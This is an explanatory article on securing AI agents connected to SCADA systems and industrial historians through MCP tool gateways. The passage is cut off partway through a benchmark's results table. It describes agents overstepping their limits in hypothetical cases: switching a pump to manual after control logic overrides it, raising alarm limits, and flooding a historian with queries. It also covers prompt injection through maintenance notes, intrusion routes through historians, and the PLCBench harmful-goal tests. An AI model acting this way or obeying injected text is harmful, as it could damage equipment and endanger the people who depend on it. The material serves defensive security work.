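# Security risks of AI access to SCADA systems and industrial historians, and how tool gateways limit them

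## Control systems, historians, agents and gateways

Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems are the software and equipment that operators use to monitor and control an industrial process from one place, such as a water network, pipeline, power grid or railway. Many plants also keep a historian, a database that stores time-stamped measurements and events, often for years. Both are part of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. Companies have begun to connect these systems to agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop and choose each action based on the results of the last. An engineer can ask an agent in plain words why a tank ran high overnight, or tell it to start a pump. Because agents can operate equipment, their mistakes can have physical effects. One way to restrict them is a tool gateway,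 which sits between agents and the programs that provide their tools, and controls which tools the agents can see and which calls go through.

### From sensor to historian

The basic unit of control is a loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how it works. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the level in a tank, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a setpoint, which is the target value, and calculates a command. An actuator (a valve, a breaker, a pump motor) carries out the command, the process changes, and the sensor measures again. One pass takes from milliseconds to minutes.

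In a water network, the controller is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs control logic that an engineer wrote in advance, and sends commands to actuators. The PLC can hold a tank at its set level without instructions from the control centre, so a remote site can keep pumping after its radio link to the centre fails.

The SCADA server gathers data from the PLCs, shows it to operators and passes the operators' commands back to the PLCs. In one of NIST's example systems, the control centre polls field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, sends new setpoints when required, and monitors for urgent alarms. Operators work from graphical screens, and IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* lists start, stop, change setpoint and switch mode as the kinds of command they send. Each named data point in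 the system, such as a tank level or a pump command, is called a tag.

The historian collects tag values and stores them with timestamps. The PLC reads the sensor, the SCADA server fetches the reading at its next poll, and the historian saves a copy of the SCADA server's value. With a 60-second poll, even the newest entry may be a minute old.

Where a failure could injure people, a plant may add a safety instrumented system, which brings equipment to a safe state regardless of what the ordinary controls command. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators. Designers traditionally kept these systems physically and logically separate from the control network, but NIST notes that some modern products combine the two and let them communicate. An agent with access to the control system could then have a more direct route to the safety system than the plant's older drawings show.

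### Why controllers accept commands from any sender

On many older industrial networks, a command is a short message that specifies a device, a data point and a new value. The message includes no proof of who sent it. A PLC that receives a well-formed command of this kind executes it.

The reason is mostly historical. Early OT ran on isolated networks with proprietary protocols, and its designers cared about reliability and uptime. Anyone who could send a message was already inside the plant, so physical security took the place of passwords. Companies later connected these networks to their business systems but kept the protocols. NIST adds that older devices often lack encryption, error logging and password protection, and may not have the computing power to support them.

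In February 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a study of why insecure protocols remain in use, based on interviews with operators in the water, transport, chemical, energy and food sectors. With these protocols, CISA warned, "threat actors can impersonate a device or modify a message in transit" (quoted by MeriTalk). More secure versions have existed since the early 2000s. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* names several, including DNP3 Secure Authentication and Modbus Security, and reports the operators' objections. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the original component. Some protection messages in electrical substations must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators doubted that older devices could do the cryptography in time. Digital certificates also expire, and an expired one might cause a device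 to drop a safety message.

The reluctance came partly from confusing signing with encryption. Signing a message proves who sent it and that nobody altered it, while encryption hides its contents. Many operators assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, and feared they would be unable to read their own traffic. Signing alone would stop forged commands and leave the traffic readable.

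Replacement will be slow because OT equipment stays in service for a long time. According to NIST, replacing all of it in the short or medium term is sometimes neither economically nor technically feasible. In a plant with such equipment, any check on who is sending a command has to happen before the command reaches the PLC.

### The Purdue levels

Plants limit who can reach the controllers by dividing the network. The Purdue model, the usual way to describe these divisions, sorts equipment by its distance from the physical process. The table follows the version in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance written jointly by nine agencies from seven countries. The table adds the industrial DMZ, a buffer network through which the business and control networks exchange data.

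| Level | What stands there | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Agents and language models for business processes; analysis of exported plant data |
| Between 3 and 4 | Industrial DMZ, often with a copy of the historian | (not a level of its own in CISA's table) |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian | Models that predict maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
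| 2 | SCADA server and operator screens | Models that detect early signs of equipment faults |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models, for instance to detect anomalies |
| 0 | Sensors, valves, pumps, motors | Source of data for models elsewhere |

NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels. A computer at Level 4 should have no direct path to Levels 2, 1 or 0, and the DMZ should block direct traffic between the business network and the plant. This is why office staff read a copy of the historian while the original stays on the plant side. Other designs group assets into zones with controlled conduits between them, or replace a firewall with a data diode, a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction.

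According to CISA, language models typically sit at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. An agent that can start a pump departs from that pattern because a decision made at the upper levels takes effect at the lowest.

### The agent loop and the Model Context Protocol

An agent's behaviour is much harder to predict than that of a PLC, which runs the same logic on every cycle. The program around the model sends it the user's request, the conversation so far and a list of tools with their descriptions. The model returns either an answer for the user or a structured request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the program makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. This repeats until the model returns an answer instead of a tool request.

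Engineers usually build some randomness into a model's output, as CISA points out, so the same request can lead to different tool calls at different times. The model also receives everything as text, including the user's request, the tool descriptions, and the values and comments a database returns, and it has no reliable way to tell instructions from data.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, is an open protocol through which an agent finds and calls tools in other software. It has become very common. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of its developer kits above 400 million a month, four times the figure at the start of the year, though downloads reveal nothing about how many plants use it. MCP has three kinds of participant:

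- The host is the application that the user works in. It runs the loop, holds the full conversation, and handles consent and security policy.
- A client is a connector inside the host. Each client talks to exactly one server.
- A server offers functions or data to the client. A server that offers tools, such as "read tag" or "query history", is a tool server in the vocabulary used here.

Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Features* divides what servers can offer into three kinds, according to who controls them. The user picks a prompt, which is a template such as "write the shift report". The application manages resources, which are data such as a pump manual. The model controls when it calls a tool. Starting a pump would be a tool, so the model would control it unless somebody added a further check.

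The tools page of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. But it also states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level, so a host that skips the consent screen still produces valid messages.

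According to the architecture page of the Model Context Protocol, a server is designed to receive only the information it needs and cannot read the whole conversation. This isolation protects the user's privacy, but it also means that a tool server receives a request to start a pump without the reasons behind it. The server cannot determine whether the request originated with the engineer or with a stray comment in a maintenance file.

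In July 2026, MCP dropped the opening handshake and the session that later requests belonged to (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and list of capabilities. This identity is a name and version number that the client supplies about itself, so proof of who is calling has to come from the separate authorization layer. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) notes on the release candidate, each request also states its method and the tool's name in its headers, so that intermediate software can sort traffic without opening the message. The notes also require servers to reject a request whose headers and body disagree.

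This only partly helps a plant. The header shows that a call would write to a pump, but the body specifies which pump and what value, so a checkpoint that reads only headers cannot tell a harmless start from a dangerous one. A self-contained request also includes no history. If starting one pump is safe only while another is off, the checkpoint has to look up the other pump's state itself.

### What a tool gateway is, and the other things called gateways

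A tool gateway acts as both a server and a client in MCP, whose architecture has no separate role for gateways. The host's client connects to the gateway as though it were a server, and the gateway connects to the real tool servers as a client. It can remove tools from the list before the model receives it, and it can allow or refuse calls.

In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose a security gateway partly because they concluded, from a study and interviews with 20 participants, that users know little about agent security and tire of warnings. They argue that a gateway can mitigate both problems. They were concerned with malicious tool servers, so they place the trust boundary between client and server and treat everything the server sends as suspect. In a plant, the gateway must also treat the client's requests as suspect, because those requests would cause the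 damage.

Industrial vendors use the word "gateway" for several other products. Some sell the SCADA server itself under that name. A protocol converter, which bridges a network of field devices to another network, is also commonly called a gateway. It translates valid commands faithfully but generally does not identify agents or tools. CISA's study of insecure protocols describes a third product, which "wraps" old traffic in a protected channel between two network segments. The channel authenticates messages between those segments but does not stop a bad command from an authorized sender. A fourth product, the unidirectional gateway, is a data diode. A plant may own all four and still have nothing that examines an agent's calls.

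### Two pumping stations

The examples from here on use two invented, identical stations, Station A and Station B, which draw water from one main that can deliver 250 m³/h. Each station has a pump that moves 180 m³/h into a tank with a floor area of 50 m². Each tank normally holds 7 m of water and overflows at 10 m. At 9.5 m, a hard-wired switch cuts power to the station's pump without involving the PLC or any other computer. The switch is simpler than a safety instrumented system, but both provide protection that does not depend on the controls.

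If the pump runs continuously at 180 m³/h and no water leaves the tank, the level rises 3.6 m an hour, or 6 cm a minute. The water rises from its normal level to the switch in about 42 minutes. If the switch failed, the tank would overflow 50 minutes after the pump started.

The shared main is vulnerable because it can supply only one pump at a time. It can deliver 250 m³/h, and each pump takes 180. Running both would take 360 m³/h, and the pressure in the main would fall. Neither switch prevents this, because each responds only to the level in its own tank. Each PLC likewise controls only one station. The rule against running both pumps together is held in the operators' instructions and memory.

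The placement of the software follows the Purdue levels. An engineer uses a host application on the business network, at Level 4. The industrial DMZ contains the tool gateway, a historian tool server and a copy of the historian. A second tool server, at Level 3, can write to the SCADA server. The host needs only one MCP client because the gateway presents the tools of both servers.

### One query and one command

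Suppose the engineer wants to know the highest level in Tank B last night and logs in to the host with a personal company account. The host sends the question and the list of tools to the language model at an outside provider, which bills the company through the company's key. The model proposes a call to "query history" with the level tag of Tank B, a start time and an end time. The model never holds a plant credential.

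The host's client sends the call to the tool gateway with an access token, a digital pass that the company's login system issued to the engineer. The gateway checks the token, confirms that its rules let this engineer read this tag, and forwards the call to the historian tool server under its own service credential. The tool server logs on to the historian copy with a read-only account that all users of the tool share. The copy returns 7.4 m at 03:10. The figure goes back through the tool server, the gateway and the client to the host, and the model puts it into a sentence.

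This exchange involves no contact with the station, because other systems had already passed the reading up during the night. Station B's PLC read the level sensor, and the SCADA server polled the PLC without a credential, because their protocol doesn't support one. The historian fetched the value from the SCADA server under a service account, and a replication program copied it into the DMZ under a separate account.

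A command has to go all the way down. The engineer now types "start the pump at Station B", and the request passes through these hands:

| From | To | What passes | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Host | The instruction in plain words | Engineer's own account |
| Host | Language model | Instruction, conversation, list of tools | Company's key for the model provider |
| Host's client | Tool gateway | Call to "start pump", with Station B as its argument | Engineer's access token |
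| Tool gateway | SCADA tool server | The same call, if the rules allow it | Gateway's service credential |
| SCADA tool server | SCADA server | New value for the pump-command tag | Service account with operator rights |
| SCADA server | Station B's PLC | Message with the new value | None |
| Station B's PLC | Pump motor | Electrical signal | None |

The model returns its proposed call to the host between the second and third rows. At the end of the chain, the PLC acts on the new value in its next cycle, and the SCADA server reads the pump's running status at its next poll. If the tool server replies before that poll, "success" means only that the SCADA server accepted the new tag value. The pump may not have started; with the tank at 9.5 m, the hard-wired switch would keep it off.

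Calls identify a person only as far as the gateway. The SCADA server's log shows the same service account for every engineer and agent, and the PLC receives no sender identity to log. The gateway's log may be the only record on the plant's side that connects the engineer to the pump. The service account also needs enough rights for all its users, so a call that gets past the gateway arrives with more authority than any one of them may have. A plant could pass the engineer's identity on to the SCADA server if its product supports that, but commands to an older PLC would still be anonymous.

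### The threat model

While Pump A is running, the SCADA tool server can receive an identical call to start Pump B in four quite different situations.

The agent may make a mistake. For example, the engineer asks it to bring Tank B back to its normal level, and it starts the pump without checking Station A, or based on a reading that it made up. CISA warns that models can fabricate plausible but false data, and advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. Stronger logins would not prevent this mistake, because every credential is valid. A rule that compares the command with the state of the other pump would stop the command.

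An agent that is working correctly can also be misled by what it reads. In prompt injection, the model treats text in that material as an instruction. In a plant, the text might be in a maintenance note, an alarm message or a tool description. An attacker doesn't need an account on the plant's systems, only a way to get text to the agent. The agent then makes the resulting tool call with the engineer's token, even if the engineer asked only for a summary.

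In the third situation, the threat comes from the engineer. NIST lists disgruntled employees, malicious insiders and staff who fail to follow procedures among the threats to OT. Any of them can use an agent, and the agent does what its user tells it. A confirmation screen is little help when the person who wants the pump to run is also the one who clicks "yes". Approval by a colleague, or a limit that the user cannot change, would be more effective.

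An intruder who brings an agent has the widest choice of routes. They can use a stolen token to call the gateway from their own software, which need not show anyone a consent screen. If they have a foothold on the control network, they can bypass the gateway and have their agent send messages directly to Station B's PLC, which accepts a well-formed command from any sender. The gateway restricts this intruder only if there is no other network path to the controller.

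## What can go wrong when an agent only reads

An agent with read-only access cannot start a pump, but it can still do harm in four ways. It can disclose plant data to outsiders, give wrong advice based on false data, overload the historian with queries, or add a connection that an intruder can use to reach plant systems.

### Disclosure

CISA distinguishes two kinds of OT data. Engineering configuration data includes network diagrams, asset inventories, descriptions of operating sequences, safety information, logic diagrams and schematics. It stays useful to an attacker for a long time because OT infrastructure rarely changes, as Dark Reading noted in its coverage of an earlier set of government principles. Ephemeral data consists of measurements such as temperatures, pressures and flow rates. A single tank level reading is of little use by the next day, but CISA still advises owners to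 protect these measurements because an outsider could use them to learn about a company's activities and how its systems behave.

A historian holds both kinds. Most of its contents are measurements, but it also needs a list of tags with their names and units, and often their alarm limits. That list comes close to an asset inventory. Measurements also become more revealing as they accumulate. With a year of data from the two pumping stations, a stranger could reconstruct much of what the plant's engineers know:

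| What the agent can read | What a stranger could work out |
|---|---|
| Tag names | There are two stations, each with a pump and a tank |
| Alarm limits | How far the level can move before an operator gets a warning |
| Pump flow, and the level while no water leaves the tank | The tank's floor area: 180 m³/h divided by a rise of 3.6 m/h is 50 m² |
| Level and pump status on a day when the pump cut out | Something stops the pump at 9.5 m |
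| Status of both pumps over the year | The pumps never run together, so they may share a limited supply |

The last row is the most sensitive, because neither station's cut-off switch would stop an intruder who ran both pumps together.

Intruders look for this kind of information. Dragos (2026), which sells OT security, reported that a group it calls VOLTZITE extracted configuration files and alarm data through engineering workstations, the computers on which engineers program controllers. The group was investigating which conditions would make a process shut down. Another group, AZURITE, stole network diagrams, alarm data and process information. Dragos' *Launched* (2026) describes the data AZURITE stole as "only useful for disrupting operations".

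Plant data can have commercial value too. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Night Dragon* (2025) describes a campaign, probably begun in 2007, that took OT information, exploration data and contract bids from at least five energy companies and possibly as many as 12. The laboratory puts the potential damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars. None of these accounts involves a language-model agent, and VOLTZITE and AZURITE targeted workstations. The accounts are therefore evidence that intruders want the data, but they offer little basis for estimating how often it would leak through an agent.

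An agent that can search both the historian and the maintenance files could do much of the searching that intruders once had to do themselves, in response to one plain-language request. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data from Information Repositories* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes a campaign against oil and gas companies between 2011 and 2013. The intruders searched document stores for system manuals, lists of remote sites and staff, user credentials, and any document containing the letters "SCAD". Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* explains that an attacker no longer has to guess how the process behaves. In PLCBench, a set of tests covered in the next section, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker could observe the process in more detail.

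Data can also leave the plant without an intruder. For example, the outside model provider received Tank B's reading of 7.4 m along with the engineer's question. One reading hardly matters, but months of questions about trends and alarms could give the provider a detailed record of the plant, depending on what it keeps. CISA warns that if the provider trains or updates a model on the data, the model may retain it "statistically" for longer. A measurement that would have lost its value within a day could then persist for as long as the model is in use.

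CISA advises against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by an outside party. It also notes that a foreign provider may have to obey orders from its own government that conflict with the customer's interests. A contract can specify where the provider stores the data, what encryption it uses and whether it may train models on the data, but can't exempt the provider from the law.

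A contract also doesn't cover an employee who pastes a trend into a public chatbot. *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, an article in the trade magazine *Food Engineering*, warns about such unapproved use, known as "shadow AI", and cites a 2025 IBM study in which 20% of respondents reported a breach that involved it. The same study found that 13% of organisations had suffered breaches of their AI models or applications, and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls. As the magazine acknowledges, these breaches happened at the enterprise level, so the percentages aren't rates for plants. The 97% also needs to be compared with the share among organisations that had no breach, many of which may have lacked the same controls.

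The most complete remedy is to run the model on the company's own hardware. A company that uses an outside model can send it less data. The historian can calculate last night's highest level and return only that number instead of the whole night's readings. The tool server can leave out alarm limits and replace tag names with neutral labels, although a model given only "Level 14" is more likely to pick the wrong tag. CISA also recommends recording which data leaves, from which asset and under whose identity, and inspecting prompts and outputs for sensitive material. These records would also help when injected instructions cause the agent to send data to an attacker, a problem covered in a later section.

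### False data

A historian sample normally has three parts: a value, a time and a quality mark that rates the reading's reliability. *AI Powered OT DevOps* (Hawkes, 2026) uses the industry abbreviation "VTQ" for these parts in a slide about possible tool servers for historians. If a tool server returns only the value, the model can't distinguish a fresh reading from an old one and writes "Tank B is at 7 m" in either case.

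Suppose the program that copies the historian into the DMZ stops at 22:00, when Tank B is at 7 m. Station B's pump starts at the same moment, and no water leaves the tank. At 22:30 an engineer asks how much longer the pump can run. The copy returns its latest value, 7 m, and the agent calculates that the pump has about 42 minutes before the switch cuts its power. The tank is actually at 8.8 m, and the switch will trip in about 12 minutes. The tank won't overflow, but the pump will stop half an hour earlier than the engineer expects.

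A timestamp would expose that error but not a scaling mistake. Suppose a technician replaces a level sensor that measures 0 to 10 m with one that measures 0 to 12 m. The technician updates the PLC and the operator screen but forgets the historian, which in this plant receives the raw signal and converts it to metres. When the water is at 8.4 m, the sensor sends 70% of its full signal and the historian stores 7 m. The timestamp is current, the quality mark is good, and the trend has its usual shape because every reading is too low by the same proportion. An agent that looks for anything unusual in the tank data is unlikely to notice the error.

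An intruder could also change the stored values deliberately. The PLC doesn't take its readings from the historian, so the pump would keep running as before, and the change would affect only the people and programs that use the stored data. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Historian* (2023) lists alarm suppression among the techniques that apply to historians, along with attacks in which an intruder sits between two systems and can alter their traffic. An agent can make such tampering harder to notice, because an engineer who receives a one-sentence answer doesn't see the suspiciously flat line that a chart may show.

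The remedy is to check the agent's report against a second measurement. CISA recommends that companies train staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, and gives vibration, temperature, voltage and the human senses as examples. At Station B, an operator could read a pressure gauge at the foot of the tank, where water 7 m deep exerts about 69 kPa and water 8.4 m deep about 82 kPa. If the gauge shows 82 kPa when the agent reports 7 m, one of them is wrong and the operator should find out which before acting on either.

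The operator can also check the level readings against the pump's flow meter. In half an hour the pump adds 90 m³, which should raise the level by 1.8 m if no water leaves the tank. The stalled copy would show no rise, and the badly scaled historian would show 1.5 m. When customers are drawing water, the operator also has to subtract the outflow, which requires a meter on the outlet.

Both checks work only if the second measurement arrives by a different route. If the agent fetches the gauge pressure from the same stalled copy, it gets two old readings that agree. An intruder who can alter the stored level can probably alter the stored pressure too. The SCADA server's screen is a better comparison because its values don't pass through the historian, though it would still repeat a faulty sensor's error. The gauge on the tank depends on neither the historian nor the SCADA server.

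Staff may not check the agent's answers. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI can miss safety-related information that the AI misses, and can lose the skill to run equipment manually. Checking every answer would also take up much of the time the agent saves. A plant could reasonably require a second measurement before anyone changes how equipment runs on an agent's advice, and accept less checking for a monthly report. The tool server can help by returning the time, quality and units with each value, and by not presenting an old reading as the current one.

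### Overload

In May 2026, Hawkes, a product manager at the industrial software company AVEVA, said at the company's conference in Milan that an agent could "quickly overwhelm your production Historian". AVEVA sells historians, and at the same event it was promoting ways to connect agents to its products.

In his example, an engineer asks an agent to analyse the performance of Boiler 2 over the last month. The agent searches for all tags, narrows the search to boiler tags and finds 200 boilers. It then asks the historian for a month of history for all 200, instead of just Boiler 2. When that query times out, the agent requests the history one boiler at a time. Next it asks for all the boilers' events, and when that query also times out, it requests those one boiler at a time too.

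Hawkes doesn't give the number of tags or the sampling rate. If each boiler had 20 tags and the historian stored one value per tag per second, the 200 boilers would have 4,000 tags, and the request for 30 days of data (2,592,000 seconds) would cover about 10.4 billion values.

| Thirty days of data | One value a second | Hourly averages |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 boilers | 10.4 billion | 2.88 million |
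| Boiler 2 alone | 51.8 million | 14,400 |

Many historians store a new value only when a reading changes noticeably, so the real number could be much lower. Even so, both corrections reduce it greatly. Using hourly averages divides the number of values by 3,600, and limiting the data to the boiler the engineer asked about divides it by another 200.

Retrying after a timeout can add to the historian's load, because the tool server stops waiting but the historian may still be running the first query when the next one arrives. Splitting the request by boiler doesn't reduce the total, because 200 queries for 51.8 million values each still add up to 10.4 billion values.

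The PLCs would continue to control the boilers throughout, but operators might have to wait for their trend charts. An overloaded historian could also fail to store new readings, which would leave gaps in the data for later analysis. MITRE ATT&CK lists denial of service among the techniques that apply to historians, and an agent could cause one by accident. A chart in Hawkes' slides shows processor and storage load rising with the number of items returned. He labels it as an illustration and reports no measured overload, so his warning is best read as a vendor's description of a plausible failure.

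The simplest protection is to have the agent query a copy of the historian. A heavy query then slows the copy for the office staff who use it, while the original keeps recording. However, the copy can fall behind the original, and if it does, the agent receives stale data.

Averages help most when the historian has calculated them in advance. If it calculates them on request, it must still read the raw values, so averaging reduces only the data it sends. A limit on network traffic doesn't restrict this reading either. CISA's fictional example of an AI system that predicts generator failures caps data collection at 80% of the network's bandwidth, but a query that reads ten billion values and returns a single average would stay well under that cap. The gateway therefore needs limits on the query itself, such as the number of tags and the time range, which a later section covers.

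### The historian as a stepping stone

Historians sit near the plant boundary because they collect data from the control network for people on both sides. According to MITRE ATT&CK, engineers and business analysts commonly need to reach that data from the corporate network. Companies also tend to arrange historians in layers, with local ones feeding a larger one for the whole site. As a result, many historians have remote services that computers outside the control network can reach. MITRE adds that many vendors now design their software to transfer data across the boundary so that business systems don't have to connect to the historian inside the plant.

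According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Historian Compromise*, an intruder who takes over a historian gains a foothold in the control system and access to the stored information. If the historian is dual-homed (connected to both networks), it can also provide a route from one to the other. MITRE has since deprecated this entry as a separate technique, but its current page on historians lists 39 techniques that apply to them.

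The clearest documented case comes from the December 2016 attack on the Ukrainian grid operator Ukrenergo. Slowik (2018) reconstructed it for Dragos from logs and forensic data in *Anatomy of an attack*. The intruders entered the business network by October at the latest, possibly through a phishing campaign in January, and most likely collected login details there. On 1 December they created two accounts on a control-side device that either was connected to both networks or could be reached from the business network.

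On 12 December the attackers began working from a database server inside the control network and accessed two similar servers. The database server may have been a historian. Slowik infers this because a database server in such an environment "can act as a type of data historian", but the logs don't confirm it. In slides on the attack, he describes all three servers as connected to production equipment.

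From these servers the intruders tried one administrator login on more than 100 machines. They used the database software to run operating-system commands and copied their malware, known as CRASHOVERRIDE or Industroyer, to computers that could communicate with substation equipment. They launched the malware shortly before midnight on 17 December. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report*, Kyiv and the surrounding region lost power for over an hour.

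The intruders crossed into the control network through the earlier device, and the database servers became useful afterwards because they could reach so many other machines. Apart from a widely available tool for stealing passwords, Slowik found no malware in the data until the final payload. Before that, the intruders relied on valid logins and the database's ordinary functions. Idaho National Laboratory counted 31 techniques in the attack, 29 of them used before the event that cut the power, so the defenders had time to notice the intrusion.

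Other cases are known only in outline. *Bow Tie Model of Destructive Malware*, by Mlcoch and Michaud-Soucy, presents a three-month study by Dragos and OSIsoft, a maker of historian software. The study is based partly on "actual incidents (and near misses)" in which destructive malware compromised historian servers, but the paper doesn't name the victims or give a number. It considers a path from an employee's workstation to the historian and from there to the control system.

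An agent adds another piece of software to this path, the historian tool server, which accepts requests from the business network and holds a login for the historian. Even if the agent can only call "query history" with a tag and two times, an intruder who takes over the tool server can use the login for anything the historian permits. If the account can run commands on the historian's server, as the intruders' access could in Ukraine, the intruder can use a connection meant for reading to run programs. The account should therefore be able to read only the necessary data, and administrators should turn off any database function that runs operating-system commands.

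Mlcoch and Michaud-Soucy give particular attention to a blunter measure, cutting the historian's connections when an attack threatens. This works against every kind of threat in their model, and historians can typically continue in a reduced mode. But the two concede that the effect is short-lived, because the business needs its data back. In the meantime, an agent that reads a copy of the data outside the disconnected system would still get answers, all based on values from before the connection closed.

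A lasting arrangement lets data out of the plant without letting connections in. CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data outward, so that the AI system has no persistent access to the OT network. NCSC (2026), the UK's cyber security agency, and partner agencies published guidance on OT connections in January. According to *New OT connectivity guidance*, a summary by the security vendor Integrity360, the agencies recommend copying historians into the DMZ by one-way transfer, with no inbound connection from the business side. If the transfer ran through a data diode, an intruder who controlled the copy could not use it to send anything back to the plant. The agent would query only the copy, so it could not overload the original. The readings could still be false, and the agent could still pass them to an outside model.

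Many plants fall short of this arrangement. Dragos found poor separation between business and control networks in 81% of its assessments, though its clients may not be typical of the industry. Where separation is poor, the copy in the DMZ may be only one of several routes between the agent's network and the original historian.

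## What can go wrong when an agent can write

A false reading does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent with write access can do harm directly, because the SCADA server passes its commands to the controllers just as it would an operator's. The damage a wrong write can do depends largely on what it changes.

### The kinds of write

The table gives one wrong write of each kind at Station B, where the PLC normally holds the tank at 7 m. In these examples, the SCADA server raises a high-level alarm at 8.5 m.

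| What the agent changes | Wrong write at Station B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Historian record | Last night's peak level goes from 7.4 m to 6.4 m | The pump runs as before, but reports based on the record are wrong |
| Setpoint | Target level goes from 7 m to 9.8 m | The PLC keeps filling the tank until the hard-wired switch cuts the pump's power at 9.5 m |
| Direct equipment command | Pump goes to manual and on | The pump runs regardless of the target level, until a person or the switch stops it |
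| Alarm limit | High-level alarm goes from 8.5 m to 9.9 m | No equipment moves, but operators lose their early warning |
| Operator screen | Level display stays at 7 m | No equipment moves, but operators see a normal tank even while it fills |
| Controller logic | The PLC loses the instruction that stops the pump at the target level | The PLC overfills the tank even when the setpoint is right |

After a setpoint change, the PLC still controls the pump, and an engineer can program it to reject a target above, say, 8 m. A direct command in manual mode takes that control away from the PLC. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on an Israeli food producer. An intruder switched valves in the refrigeration system to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and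 engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. Investigators blamed a persona directed by the Iranian state, but an agent that sent the same commands by mistake would have caused the same damage.

Changes to alarms and screens are dangerous mainly when combined with another write. According to Daily Security Review's *TwoNet Hacktivists Breach Decoy Water Treatment Plant*, a hacktivist group changed setpoints and disabled alarms within about 26 hours of breaking into a decoy plant that the security company Forescout had set up to watch intruders. An agent could make the same combination of changes without meaning any harm. For example, if an engineer asks it to stop a nuisance alarm, it might raise the alarm's limit.

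A change to controller logic is the hardest to find, because operators' screens show tag values, not the program that produces them. To find one, an engineer has to compare the running program with a trusted backup. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* reports an August 2026 warning from US agencies that intruders had used AI-assisted scripts to build tools that can read and write the memory, configuration and control programs of Siemens PLCs. The agencies think the intruders were mostly exploring to prepare for later attacks.

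### Why an accepted write may do nothing

A PLC can accept a new value without any change in the process. The agent may have written to the wrong object, such as a spare tag that the control logic never uses. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which a model edited the wrong version of an operator screen and nothing changed on the displays.

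Control logic can also overwrite the value an agent writes. If Station B's pump is in automatic mode and the tank is at 7 m, the PLC may accept "on" and replace it with "off" in its next cycle. An agent that sees that the pump isn't running might then switch it to manual and try again. The pump then starts, and the logic that would have stopped it at 7 m no longer applies.

Some controllers limit how long manual mode can last. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes such a limit in three of its four test processes. The controller returned to automatic after 30 cycles in manual (about 3 seconds), so a brief manual command had little time to move the process.

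An interlock, a rule that blocks an action while some condition holds, can stop a command too. In one of Booz Allen's runs, a local setting blocked a remote motor start. At Station B, the hard-wired switch blocks the pump from starting when the tank is at 9.5 m. But the SCADA server and the PLC may keep the "on" command. If they do and the switch resets by itself, the pump will start once customers have used enough water to lower the level, possibly after the engineer who saw the command fail has gone home.

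### How long a person has to intervene

Suppose an agent leaves Station B's pump running in manual mode, with the tank at 7 m and nobody drawing water. The level rises 3.6 m an hour, so after *t* hours it is 7 + 3.6*t* metres.

| Minutes after the start | Level | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 m | Pump starts |
| 25 | 8.5 m | High-level alarm |
| 42 | 9.5 m | Switch cuts the pump's power |
| 50 | 10.0 m | Tank overflows, if the switch has failed |

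An operator who responds to the alarm has 17 minutes before the switch acts, or 25 minutes before an overflow if the switch fails to act. This is plenty of time to click "stop" on a working screen, but it may be too little if someone has to drive to the station. At the Israeli food producer, the intruder had also changed the central controller's credentials, which locked the operators out.

Most of this margin comes from the alarm. If the agent had already moved the alarm limit to 9.9 m, the alarm would sound after 48 minutes, less than two minutes before the overflow. With a working switch, the alarm would never sound, and the operators might not learn that the pump had run for 42 minutes without control.

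If customers draw 100 m³/h, the tank gains only 80 m³/h and takes almost two hours to overflow. Operators therefore have the least time to catch the same mistake at night, when people use little water and the control room may have fewer staff.

Other mistakes at the same stations leave almost no time to respond. If the agent starts Pump B while Pump A is running, the pressure in the shared main begins to fall as soon as Pump B is up to speed, and no level alarm warns of it. A person can prevent the harm only by checking the command before it goes out.

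### PLCBench

Zhou and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeds in causing lasting physical harm through network access to a PLC. Their August 2026 study used four commercial PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. Each PLC ran a real control program and was connected to a simulation that supplied sensor values and responded to the PLC's outputs. The four simulated processes were a tank, a heater, a tank in which level and temperature affect each other, and four linked tanks.

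The tests covered five models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT 5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Sonnet 5. Each model attempted every combination of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs. Each run was limited to 100 actions or one hour. The agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and limited readings from the process. It had to work out which protocol the PLC used and what each data point did.

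Before the runs, the researchers confirmed that every combination stayed stable for an hour if left alone, and that a script with inside knowledge could reach the harmful goal. A broken test bench or an impossible task therefore can't explain a failed run. They scored the runs by applying fixed rules to network recordings and the simulator's log, and ignored what the agent claimed to have done.

| Stage | What the run had to achieve | Runs that reached it | Lost since the previous stage |
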